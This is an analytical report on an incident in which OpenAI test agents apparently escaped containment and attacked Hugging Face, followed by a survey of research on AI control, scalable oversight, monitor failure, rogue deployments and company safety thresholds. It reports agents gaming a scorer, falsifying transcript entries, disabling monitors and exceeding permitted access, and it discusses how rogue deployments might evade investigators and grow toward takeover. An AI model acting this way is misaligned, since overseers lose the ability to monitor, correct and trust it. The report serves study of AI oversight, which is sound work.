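Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier message boards in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response.

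The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the investigation arguably left out the most important parts. He thinks the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether the company has fixed the problem.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so in the text. They admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues, who saw the transcripts, report that the instructions clearly restricted each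 agent to the specified weakness.

The amount of material was a bigger obstacle than the terms. OpenAI supplied the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had AI agents read it, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

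Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first reviewer had been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the action.

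Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed one. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that he had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thought that would probably change. Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, and at least 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

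The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, because they come largely from simple searches of the records. Descriptions of why agents acted and how well they were organised are less certain, because they depend much more on what the AI readers selected and how they interpreted it. Cotra said that the team did not understand the agents' complicated organisation until the sixth and last day. Another day of work might have changed the team's understanding again.

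### Missing controls or unforeseen behaviour

Many security specialists saw an ordinary failure. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (quoted in Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI described its own negligence in a way that advertised its models' power. On this view, regulators should treat AI companies as normal firms that cut corners, require incident reports and independent audits, and hold the companies liable for harm to others.

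Others made the same case on engineering grounds. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that the whole escalation ran through one shared piece of infrastructure that had more access than it needed, and recommended narrow, short-lived credentials. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* thought the attack was noisy, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told a programme shared by the AI Now Institute that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident.

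Most of these comments predate the August reports, which partly support them. OpenAI had left its monitors off, given many agents the same login, and let a run continue after an alarm. But it had also tested its isolated environments, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the server software. Although basic practice would not have removed those flaws, it would have limited what the agents could reach through them and might well have ended the incident in June.

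The other reading is that nobody had designed controls for what the group did. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. It has an obvious interest in this interpretation, since an unprecedented event is less embarrassing than a careless one, but the outside investigators were struck by much the same thing. In comments reported by Platformer, Cotra identified changes in the scale, the cooperation between agents, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness, and made alarming forecasts on that basis. David Rein, the METR researcher who had played a rogue agent at Anthropic, thought it accurate to say that OpenAI had had a "complex mini-society of AIs" living in its systems.

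The decision on 27 June supports both readings. A control failed, since people had the information and the power to stop the run but did not use them. But they seem to have let it continue because they did not see why a message board between test agents was dangerous. If the alert had shown a human intruder passing notes inside the network, they would surely have reacted differently.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned of collusion and of attacks by groups of agents, and that December Tomašev and colleagues proposed monitored gateways and group-wide shutdowns. These earlier papers make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but OpenAI had not turned their warnings and proposals into rules for its own tests.

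The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a more relaxed version of the second reading. It borrows the idea of a normal accident from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that complex systems will sometimes fail even under perfect management. The commentary therefore recommends expecting such incidents, learning from them and getting better at responding. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet and led to the first national team for computer emergencies.

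Perrow himself concluded from his theory that society might need to redesign or abandon technologies that fail in this way, which is much closer to the case for a pause. The commentary replies that an accident may cost less than rebuilding a technology from scratch. That was true of the Morris worm and probably of the Hugging Face incident. It would not be true of an accident that people could not recover from. Supporters of control and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about whether more capable groups of agents could cause such an accident.

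If missing controls explain most of what happened, OpenAI can fix the problem by applying what it already knows. It has started to, and slowed some of its training while it did. It has been extending its monitoring and moving risky work into more strongly isolated environments, and it is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once. It also trains models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and rewards them for reporting a broken task instead of continuing with it.

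If the group's behaviour was the main cause, these measures are still worthwhile, but they mostly guard against a repeat of the same incident. Another group of agents may cooperate through something other than a package server, and for a reason other than a test score. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

A more general new rule says that when monitors raise an alert of the most severe kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The attack took about three days to develop from the first message on the new board, so 30 minutes would have been quick enough. But the rule applies only if a person or monitor rates the alert as that severe. The alert on 27 June was genuine, and staff understood what had triggered it, but they did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

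## Overseeing agents that are more capable than their monitors

The staff who let the June test continue could read the agents' messages and follow them. Advocates of a pause worry more about agents so capable that neither people nor any AI model they trust can follow what the agents are doing. Their central argument has five steps:

1. Nobody has good grounds to trust the most capable model.
2. The models that people do have grounds to trust are weaker.
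3. The gap between them may grow as companies train better models.
4. Past some gap, the weaker model misses what matters.
5. If it misses something catastrophic, people cannot learn from the mistake and try again.

If all five claims hold, developers should stop before the gap gets that wide. Defenders of control mostly accept the first, since it is the reason for having control, but dispute some of the others.

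### Why trust lags behind capability

A trusted monitor is a monitoring model that people have good reason to believe will not deceive them, usually because it is not capable enough to do so well. That reason weakens as models improve, as it did between the models METR studied in early 2026 and GPT-6 Astra. Companies that want a trusted monitor therefore tend to use an older or smaller model.

If researchers learned to read a model's aims from its internal activity, they might be able to trust a very capable model as a monitor, which would close the capability gap between monitors and agents. People can also serve as trusted monitors, but they do not become more capable every few months, as AI models do.

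Whether the gap between agents and their monitors grows depends on how quickly developers can come to trust more capable models as monitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and explains that automating the research could widen or narrow it. Automated researchers might build better monitors, but they might also build more capable models and produce far more work to check. Companies can influence the result by how they divide computing power between monitors and more capable models, so the evidence supports little more than saying that the gap may grow.

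### Rating overseers against the agents they oversee

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's early experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone or people alone. That was encouraging, but the model had no instructions to mislead anyone.

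To work out how much a gap matters when a model does try to mislead its overseer, researchers have borrowed the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. It converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The overseer wins if it catches or stops the agent, and the gap is the agent's rating minus the overseer's. With no gap, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time when the gap is 100 points, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800 points.

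The formula is useful only if the ratings have been measured. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured them by having language models play four games against each other. Each model got one rating as the overseer and another as the model trying to defeat oversight. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise with general ability, and finally level off when there was nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe.

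The table gives their estimates for an agent 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
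| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The rates are also optimistic, because they assume the best possible number of intermediate overseers between the two models. In a blog post about the study, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success falls close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, or to the level of guessing in Debate.

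These results support the pause advocates' claim that a weak overseer misses what matters. But the 15 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the 400-point figures come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The games are simple, and Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like.

The games also differed in whom extra ability helped. In Mafia, models' skill at detecting deception rose faster with general ability than their skill at deceiving. In Debate and Wargames, the overseers improved with general ability and their opponents hardly did. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more, because more capable models were more likely to write flaws that worked, though those flaws were no harder to spot. A monitor's chances therefore depend on the task as well as the capability gap, and Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight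 so that extra ability helps the overseer most.

### Measurements since then

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a test with more realistic work. Agents had to do a software task while secretly completing an unrelated side task, and METR set the monitors to raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent runs. It compared models by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can reliably handle. Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When the monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the agent's and the monitor's time horizons seemed to predict how often the agent would succeed.

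The argument for a pause depends on roughly that relationship. METR calls the work preliminary because it used only six main tasks and nine side tasks and made little effort to get the best performance from either the agents or the monitors. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) also cites earlier experiments in which stronger models deceived weak supervisors more as the capability gap grew.

The evidence on debate is more mixed. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models by having them expose each other's mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on programming and logic problems with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed. In three pairings, the judges assessed solutions markedly better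 than when they heard only from the proposer, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, debate made no difference.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A capability gap can therefore be useful if one of the more capable models helps the judge. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule.

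In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of non-expert human judges from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve. The human result is progress, but a judge who is wrong 42% of the time is far too unreliable to serve as a safeguard, and the human judges, who gained most, are too slow to monitor large numbers of agents.

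The best oversight format may also depend on how much weaker the judge is than the models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a cooperative alternative to debate, in which the models work through their disagreements one at a time. With one pair of models, it beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger judges.

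None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026 or identified a capability gap at which oversight stops being good enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using such a scalable oversight method in production.

### Having each generation check the next

Staged oversight might avoid the need for a weak model to oversee a very strong one directly. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one. If the new model passes, it becomes the trusted model that checks the next. People would have to establish trust themselves only in the first model, which would not be much more capable than they are.

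All the stages have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. The table applies the Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that a point of general ability is worth the same to both sides.

| Overseer's built-in advantage | One 400-point step | Four 100-point steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Under 2% |
| 600 points | 76% | 80% |

Without an advantage, dividing the gap into four 100-point steps makes the overseer less likely to succeed, because it wins each step 36% of the time and is very unlikely to win all four. With a 600-point advantage, the overseer is effectively 500 points ahead at each step and wins almost 95% of the time, so it wins all four in 80% of cases.

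Even when the overseer has an advantage, more steps are not always better, because each one adds a chance to fail. Two 200-point steps would succeed 83% of the time, slightly more often than four smaller ones. Staging helps much more when the gap is large. Across 1,000 points, an overseer with the same advantage would succeed 9% of the time in one step and 62% in five. The value of staged oversight therefore depends almost entirely on whether the overseer has an advantage. Engels and colleagues likewise find that when a game favours the agent, a single step seems to be best.

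Even 80% is a poor result by the standards of other industries. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. To reach a failure rate of one in 10,000 on a single step, an overseer would need to be about 1,600 points ahead after subtracting the gap.

The multiplication also leaves out what happens between stages. Catching a model in a lie does not make it honest, and if developers train it until the monitor stops flagging it, they may end up with a model that lies better. If a deceptive model passes, it oversees the next one and might approve other deceptive models, so one early mistake could corrupt every later stage while the test results still looked good.

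### Where an advantage could come from

The best-measured source of a monitor's advantage is access to the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning works better than watching only its actions. When METR let its monitors read GPT-5's reasoning, their average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%, a gain of about 230 Elo points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 72% to 78%, or about 55 points, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. Access to reasoning therefore accounts for less than half of the 600 points in the example, and probably less still with newer models such as Astra. Monitors that read internal activity could add to the advantage, but nobody has measured by how much.

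Anthropic's argument that many attempts are bound to get caught is reassuring only if the agent has to succeed many times to do serious harm and its attempts are independent. If one success is enough, each additional attempt gives the agent another chance to do that harm. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts will probably miss at least one of 100 independent attempts.

Developers can also give the overseer more computing power, for example by running several monitors and combining their verdicts. The debate experiments give little reason to expect much from this. Carro and colleagues found that a weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no way of combining AI judges' verdicts made a significant difference, even in larger groups. On panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong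 one. Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit of debate from one independent critique, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. More computing power probably helps most when a monitor needs time to search, and least when every copy misses the same problems.

The overseer also has an advantage when checking work is easier than doing it, as with mathematical proofs. But in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith expects checking to be harder for the more conceptual parts of safety research, where people have few ways to evaluate an idea besides thinking about it. This is a problem for staged oversight, because developers would depend on such research to decide whether to trust a new model. He is still fairly hopeful, because automated experiments could produce better ways of checking.

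Irving, who was later chief scientist at AISI, suggested in a June 2026 podcast interview with Tom Reed that an equally capable opponent could protect a weaker judge. His example was Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could choose when to call a vote, and waited until enough opponents had left the room. A rival as shrewd as Johnson could have pointed this out, and the other senators could then have changed the rule without being as clever as either man. Debate relies on the same idea, and it works only if the two models really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

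### What games with known answers leave out

Pause advocates can reply that all these experiments are easier than the real task. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the overseers' mistakes. A company whose agents do original research has no known answers to check against, and may not find out that its monitor missed something.

The deception was also artificial, because the models in the oversight games deceived on a prompt's instructions and had nothing at stake. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. METR's agents usually behaved quite suspiciously, and METR thinks developers could substantially improve the agents' ability to hide a side task. A model with its own reasons to deceive and much more practice might be far better at it than any of the experiments suggest.

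METR had not tuned its monitors either, and a company could prepare its own much more carefully. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low. This uncertainty makes it harder to base a safety case on the measurements, though it doesn't show that oversight will fail.

Testing stronger models may not remove it. Irving thinks the companies' plans, which combine scalable oversight, monitoring and training models to have good character, could work, but he has seen no strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and no current experiment provides data on it. As an example of how training can fail to carry over, he described Sparrow, an earlier chatbot project at DeepMind. The model was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write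 poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related objection to testing in simulations. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. You would learn little from his good behaviour there, because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job. Similarly, developers can trick a weak model into believing it has a chance to seize power, but they need to know how models that are harder to fool would behave.

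### When a miss cannot be undone

The Hugging Face incident was serious, but OpenAI survived it and changed its safeguards. The irreversibility argument concerns a failure that would leave nobody able to make such changes. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone. In their view, people can do all their testing before that point, but the methods have to work the first time they are needed after it.

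Yudkowsky develops the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) with examples from engineering and war. The most relevant to engineered control is the Viking 1 lander. NASA's engineers knew they could not repair it once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they permanently lost contact with the lander and, with it, their means of correcting the mistake. Monitors and shutdown tools are also means of correction, and OpenAI's agents have already switched some of them off.

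Yudkowsky's other examples include France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts whose planners had applied the lessons of the First World War but had not learned enough from it. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would leave time to move troops there. The Germans crossed faster, and France fell.

Critics answer that developers will have many chances to learn before any fatal test. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom a reader quotes in the comments on *Irretrievability*, expects experiments and trial and error to provide a lot of feedback about what works. Sam Marks, quoted in the same discussion, adds that models may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Carlsmith argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that people sometimes get complex technical projects right the first time,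 as with the moon landing, by practicing on similar but less dangerous ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI might take over but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn from earlier failures, so the disagreement is about how many of those lessons will still apply. The historical examples cannot settle this, because they show that a first attempt can fail despite careful preparation, while the moon landing shows that one can succeed. Small steps should help, because each new model then resembles the last. But there is still a point beyond which, in the words of a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, "failure kills the observer".

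Irreversibility mainly lowers the failure rate that people can accept from oversight. A system that succeeds in 80% of rounds is useful if people can undo its failures. If each failure is final, the chance of still being in control falls below half after just over three rounds. Engels and colleagues call the time this takes the control half-life. It would be about three years with one round a year, and about nine months with one every three months. Slowing down without improving anything would only postpone the failure. People would have to use the extra time to build better monitors or find better grounds for trust to lower the risk in each round.

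Staged oversight needs that time too. The calculation for four 100-point steps assumes that developers pause after each one until they have good reason to trust the new model. A company that finishes training a successor before it has checked the current model is taking a larger step than it planned. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the time available at each stage still matters even if AI does most of the safety research. He would rather have restraint at every new level of capability than a single long pause, with development continuing only once that level's safety standards are met.

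## The capability levels at which control is expected to fail

Carlsmith prefers restraint at every new level of capability, but developers can apply this only if they know which levels matter and can tell when a model has reached one. There is no agreed list, but the arguments about control suggest four levels at which what control has to do changes.

| Level | What agents can do | What control must achieve | Reached by December 2026? |
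|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start a rogue deployment | Find it and shut it down before it does lasting harm | Yes |
| 2 | Keep one going while people search for it | Find agents that hide and may have tampered with records and monitors | Probably not, though it is hard to be sure |
| 3 | Automate most AI research | Catch flawed or dishonest work that will shape later models | No, but AI is already speeding up research |
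| 4 | Outperform top human experts in nearly every field | Restrain agents whose work no person can follow | No |

Models may not reach these levels in order. Hiding a rogue deployment depends heavily on stealth, while automating research depends more on general ability. In early 2026, METR found that agents were far better at long software projects than at stealth or anticipating an adversary. If that pattern lasts, agents could automate much of AI research while people could still catch them, and companies could use them to improve the safeguards. If agents get better at stealth first, control could fail before research gets much faster.

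### Starting a rogue deployment

Control does not have to prevent every breach at this level. If staff find a small rogue deployment within days and can undo what it did, the company loses some computing power and perhaps some secrets. Safeguards only need to cover enough of the agents' activity for someone to notice a breach, and that person must be willing to stop the work.

Current models can carry out rogue deployments. METR thought so in March, and in July OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI had started the agents' runs itself, so this was not a rogue deployment in the strictest sense, but it did not know what the agents were doing and had not permitted it.

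Few people on either side expect control to fail permanently at this capability level. METR expected staff to find small deployments and undo most of the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that people can still learn from such failures. But the July incident suggests that companies may be slow to learn. OpenAI first saw a message board about eight weeks before it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

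### Keeping one going during an investigation

An agent that can sustain a rogue deployment will work against the people looking for it. It might falsify logs, disable monitors or bring in newer models. Investigators need some records that agents cannot alter, and monitors that do not run on the suspected model. They also need a clean copy of their systems to restore, because agents may have left themselves a way back in.

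METR judged in March that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, but that this would change substantially within months. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over AISI's hardest simulated network, though nobody was defending it, and OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring. No company has reported a rogue deployment that survived a serious search, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies can report only the deployments they find.

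In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She was writing in a personal capacity, in the same week that she and her colleagues published their investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

Cotra's forecast of what agents will be able to do assumes that capabilities keep rising extremely fast. Whether agents would try is a separate question, and she thought they might try very hard after one more jump like the one she had just investigated. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on ways to fool a scorer, whereas a typical publicly known case six months earlier involved a single agent that edited its own tests or opened an answer file.

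Cotra also described how a rogue deployment might grow. The agents would recruit more capable models as the company built them, and compromise its security and monitoring. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could come to control its research. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same systems, which would give the agents a way to take power. She called this plausible but gave no date, so her six-month figure applies only to the rogue deployment.

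The weakest step is probably the one from July's agents to agents that hide from people. July's agents falsified transcript entries to fool an automated scorer. Cotra believed they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead, but nobody has tested that. Companies have also widened their monitoring since August, which should make a covert deployment harder to establish. But some of the best evidence that models are bad at this comes from early 2026, and newer models may be much better.

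Mother Jones quotes a more extreme forecast from Paul Christiano, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. According to the same article, most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away but would not rule them out for 2027.

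### Automating most AI research

Once agents do most AI research, they help design the next models and probably the monitors for those models. Control then requires assessing the quality of the agents' work. Barriers can't do this, so reviewers have to, even though agents produce work much faster than people can read it. A flaw the reviewers miss could affect every later model.

The most detailed evidence about how close a company is to this level comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on its 11-week study at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

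This estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast on the index as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain.

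Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. But if AI takes over more research tasks, the current figure could understate future progress. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks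 several times during the study.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster and so make the risk worse. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

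Code output is a poorer guide. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From that figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even if Kwa is right, research would not necessarily go twice as fast, because researchers also wait for experiments that need computing power.

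Anthropic has not automated most of its research. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Most forecasts place this level within the next year or two. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario imagined AI rapidly improving itself, now expects this to happen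 in 2027 after all.

One year of faster progress is not much to extrapolate from, but recent forecasting errors have been underestimates. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

People disagree much more about what would follow than about the dates. Zvi Mowshowitz expects that automation this fast would probably kill everyone, and points out that governments could still stop the companies. OpenAI hopes the same automated researchers will help solve alignment. Both sides could be right about how capable the agents will be, but they disagree about whether anyone could tell good alignment work from bad before relying on it.

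### Beyond the top human experts

Proponents of control generally see it as a way to get useful work safely from models of roughly human ability, and do not expect it to work on far more capable systems.

Some developers draw a similar limit for alignment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. A leading developer's acceptance of such limits in principle is significant, but OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them and thought society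 should decide how high to set them.

There is no direct evidence about control at this level. Researchers can only extrapolate from oversight games between much weaker models, in which oversight becomes less effective as the gap between agent and overseer widens. An agent at this level would be better than the developer's experts at finding flaws in barriers and at persuading people. The developer would therefore need good reason to trust the agent, or to trust another AI system's assessment that the agent is safe.

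Control might still help a company get that far safely. The hope is that it holds long enough for automated researchers to find better grounds for trust, which the company would then rely on. In November Cotra thought some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expected that systems produced by such a feedback loop could very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict. If the move from automated research to superintelligence takes only months, people would have very little time to check whether the new grounds for trust were sound.

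### What the companies' own thresholds require

AI companies' safety policies include capability thresholds. These thresholds do not match the four levels closely, partly because the companies designed many of them to address misuse by people.

| Company and threshold | What a model must be able to do | Required response | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Understand its setting and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Regular risk assessments, with more safeguards if the risk is too high | No |
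| Google, research acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Safety case before external or high-risk internal use, and stronger security | No |
| Google, research automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | The same, with higher recommended security | No |
| OpenAI, High | Significantly increase existing risks of severe harm | Safeguards before deployment | No |
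| OpenAI, Critical | Create a new kind of severe threat, such as unaided attacks on many well-defended systems | Safeguards during development too | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Dramatically accelerate AI research | A case in its risk reports that the risk remains low | Not automatically |

Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness is the closest of these to the question of control. Situational awareness here means finding and using relevant details of the setting the model runs in. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect in April, sets the threshold at the point where, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a low bar in one sense, because Google does not have to show that the model could do so.

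Reaching the bar has modest consequences. Google must periodically assess the risk, including from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. It may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. Google can continue development without these safeguards, as long as it considers its security adequate.

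This still improves on the previous version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, which treated its levels for misalignment as exploratory and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the change but criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

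OpenAI's Critical level is the only threshold in the table with an explicit commitment to halt development. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at this level, even if the company doesn't plan to release the models. For hacking, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

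Astra soon tested the pledge. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, making Astra the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, but it also released Astra that month. In practice, reaching the most serious threshold in OpenAI's policy meant a short delay. That may have been enough if the new safeguards were good, but OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had met it.

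OpenAI has a separate Critical level for AI that improves AI. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it performs as a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that for several months. That fivefold speedup is much more than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic, so research could speed up greatly without triggering OpenAI's halt.

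*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, criticizes OpenAI for using outside evaluators for biology, hacking and sandbagging but not for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI's framework for not defining safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The post tentatively proposes a halt when models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take people two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference, though the post describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary. Outsiders could check such a threshold more easily than a company's own judgement about its safeguards.

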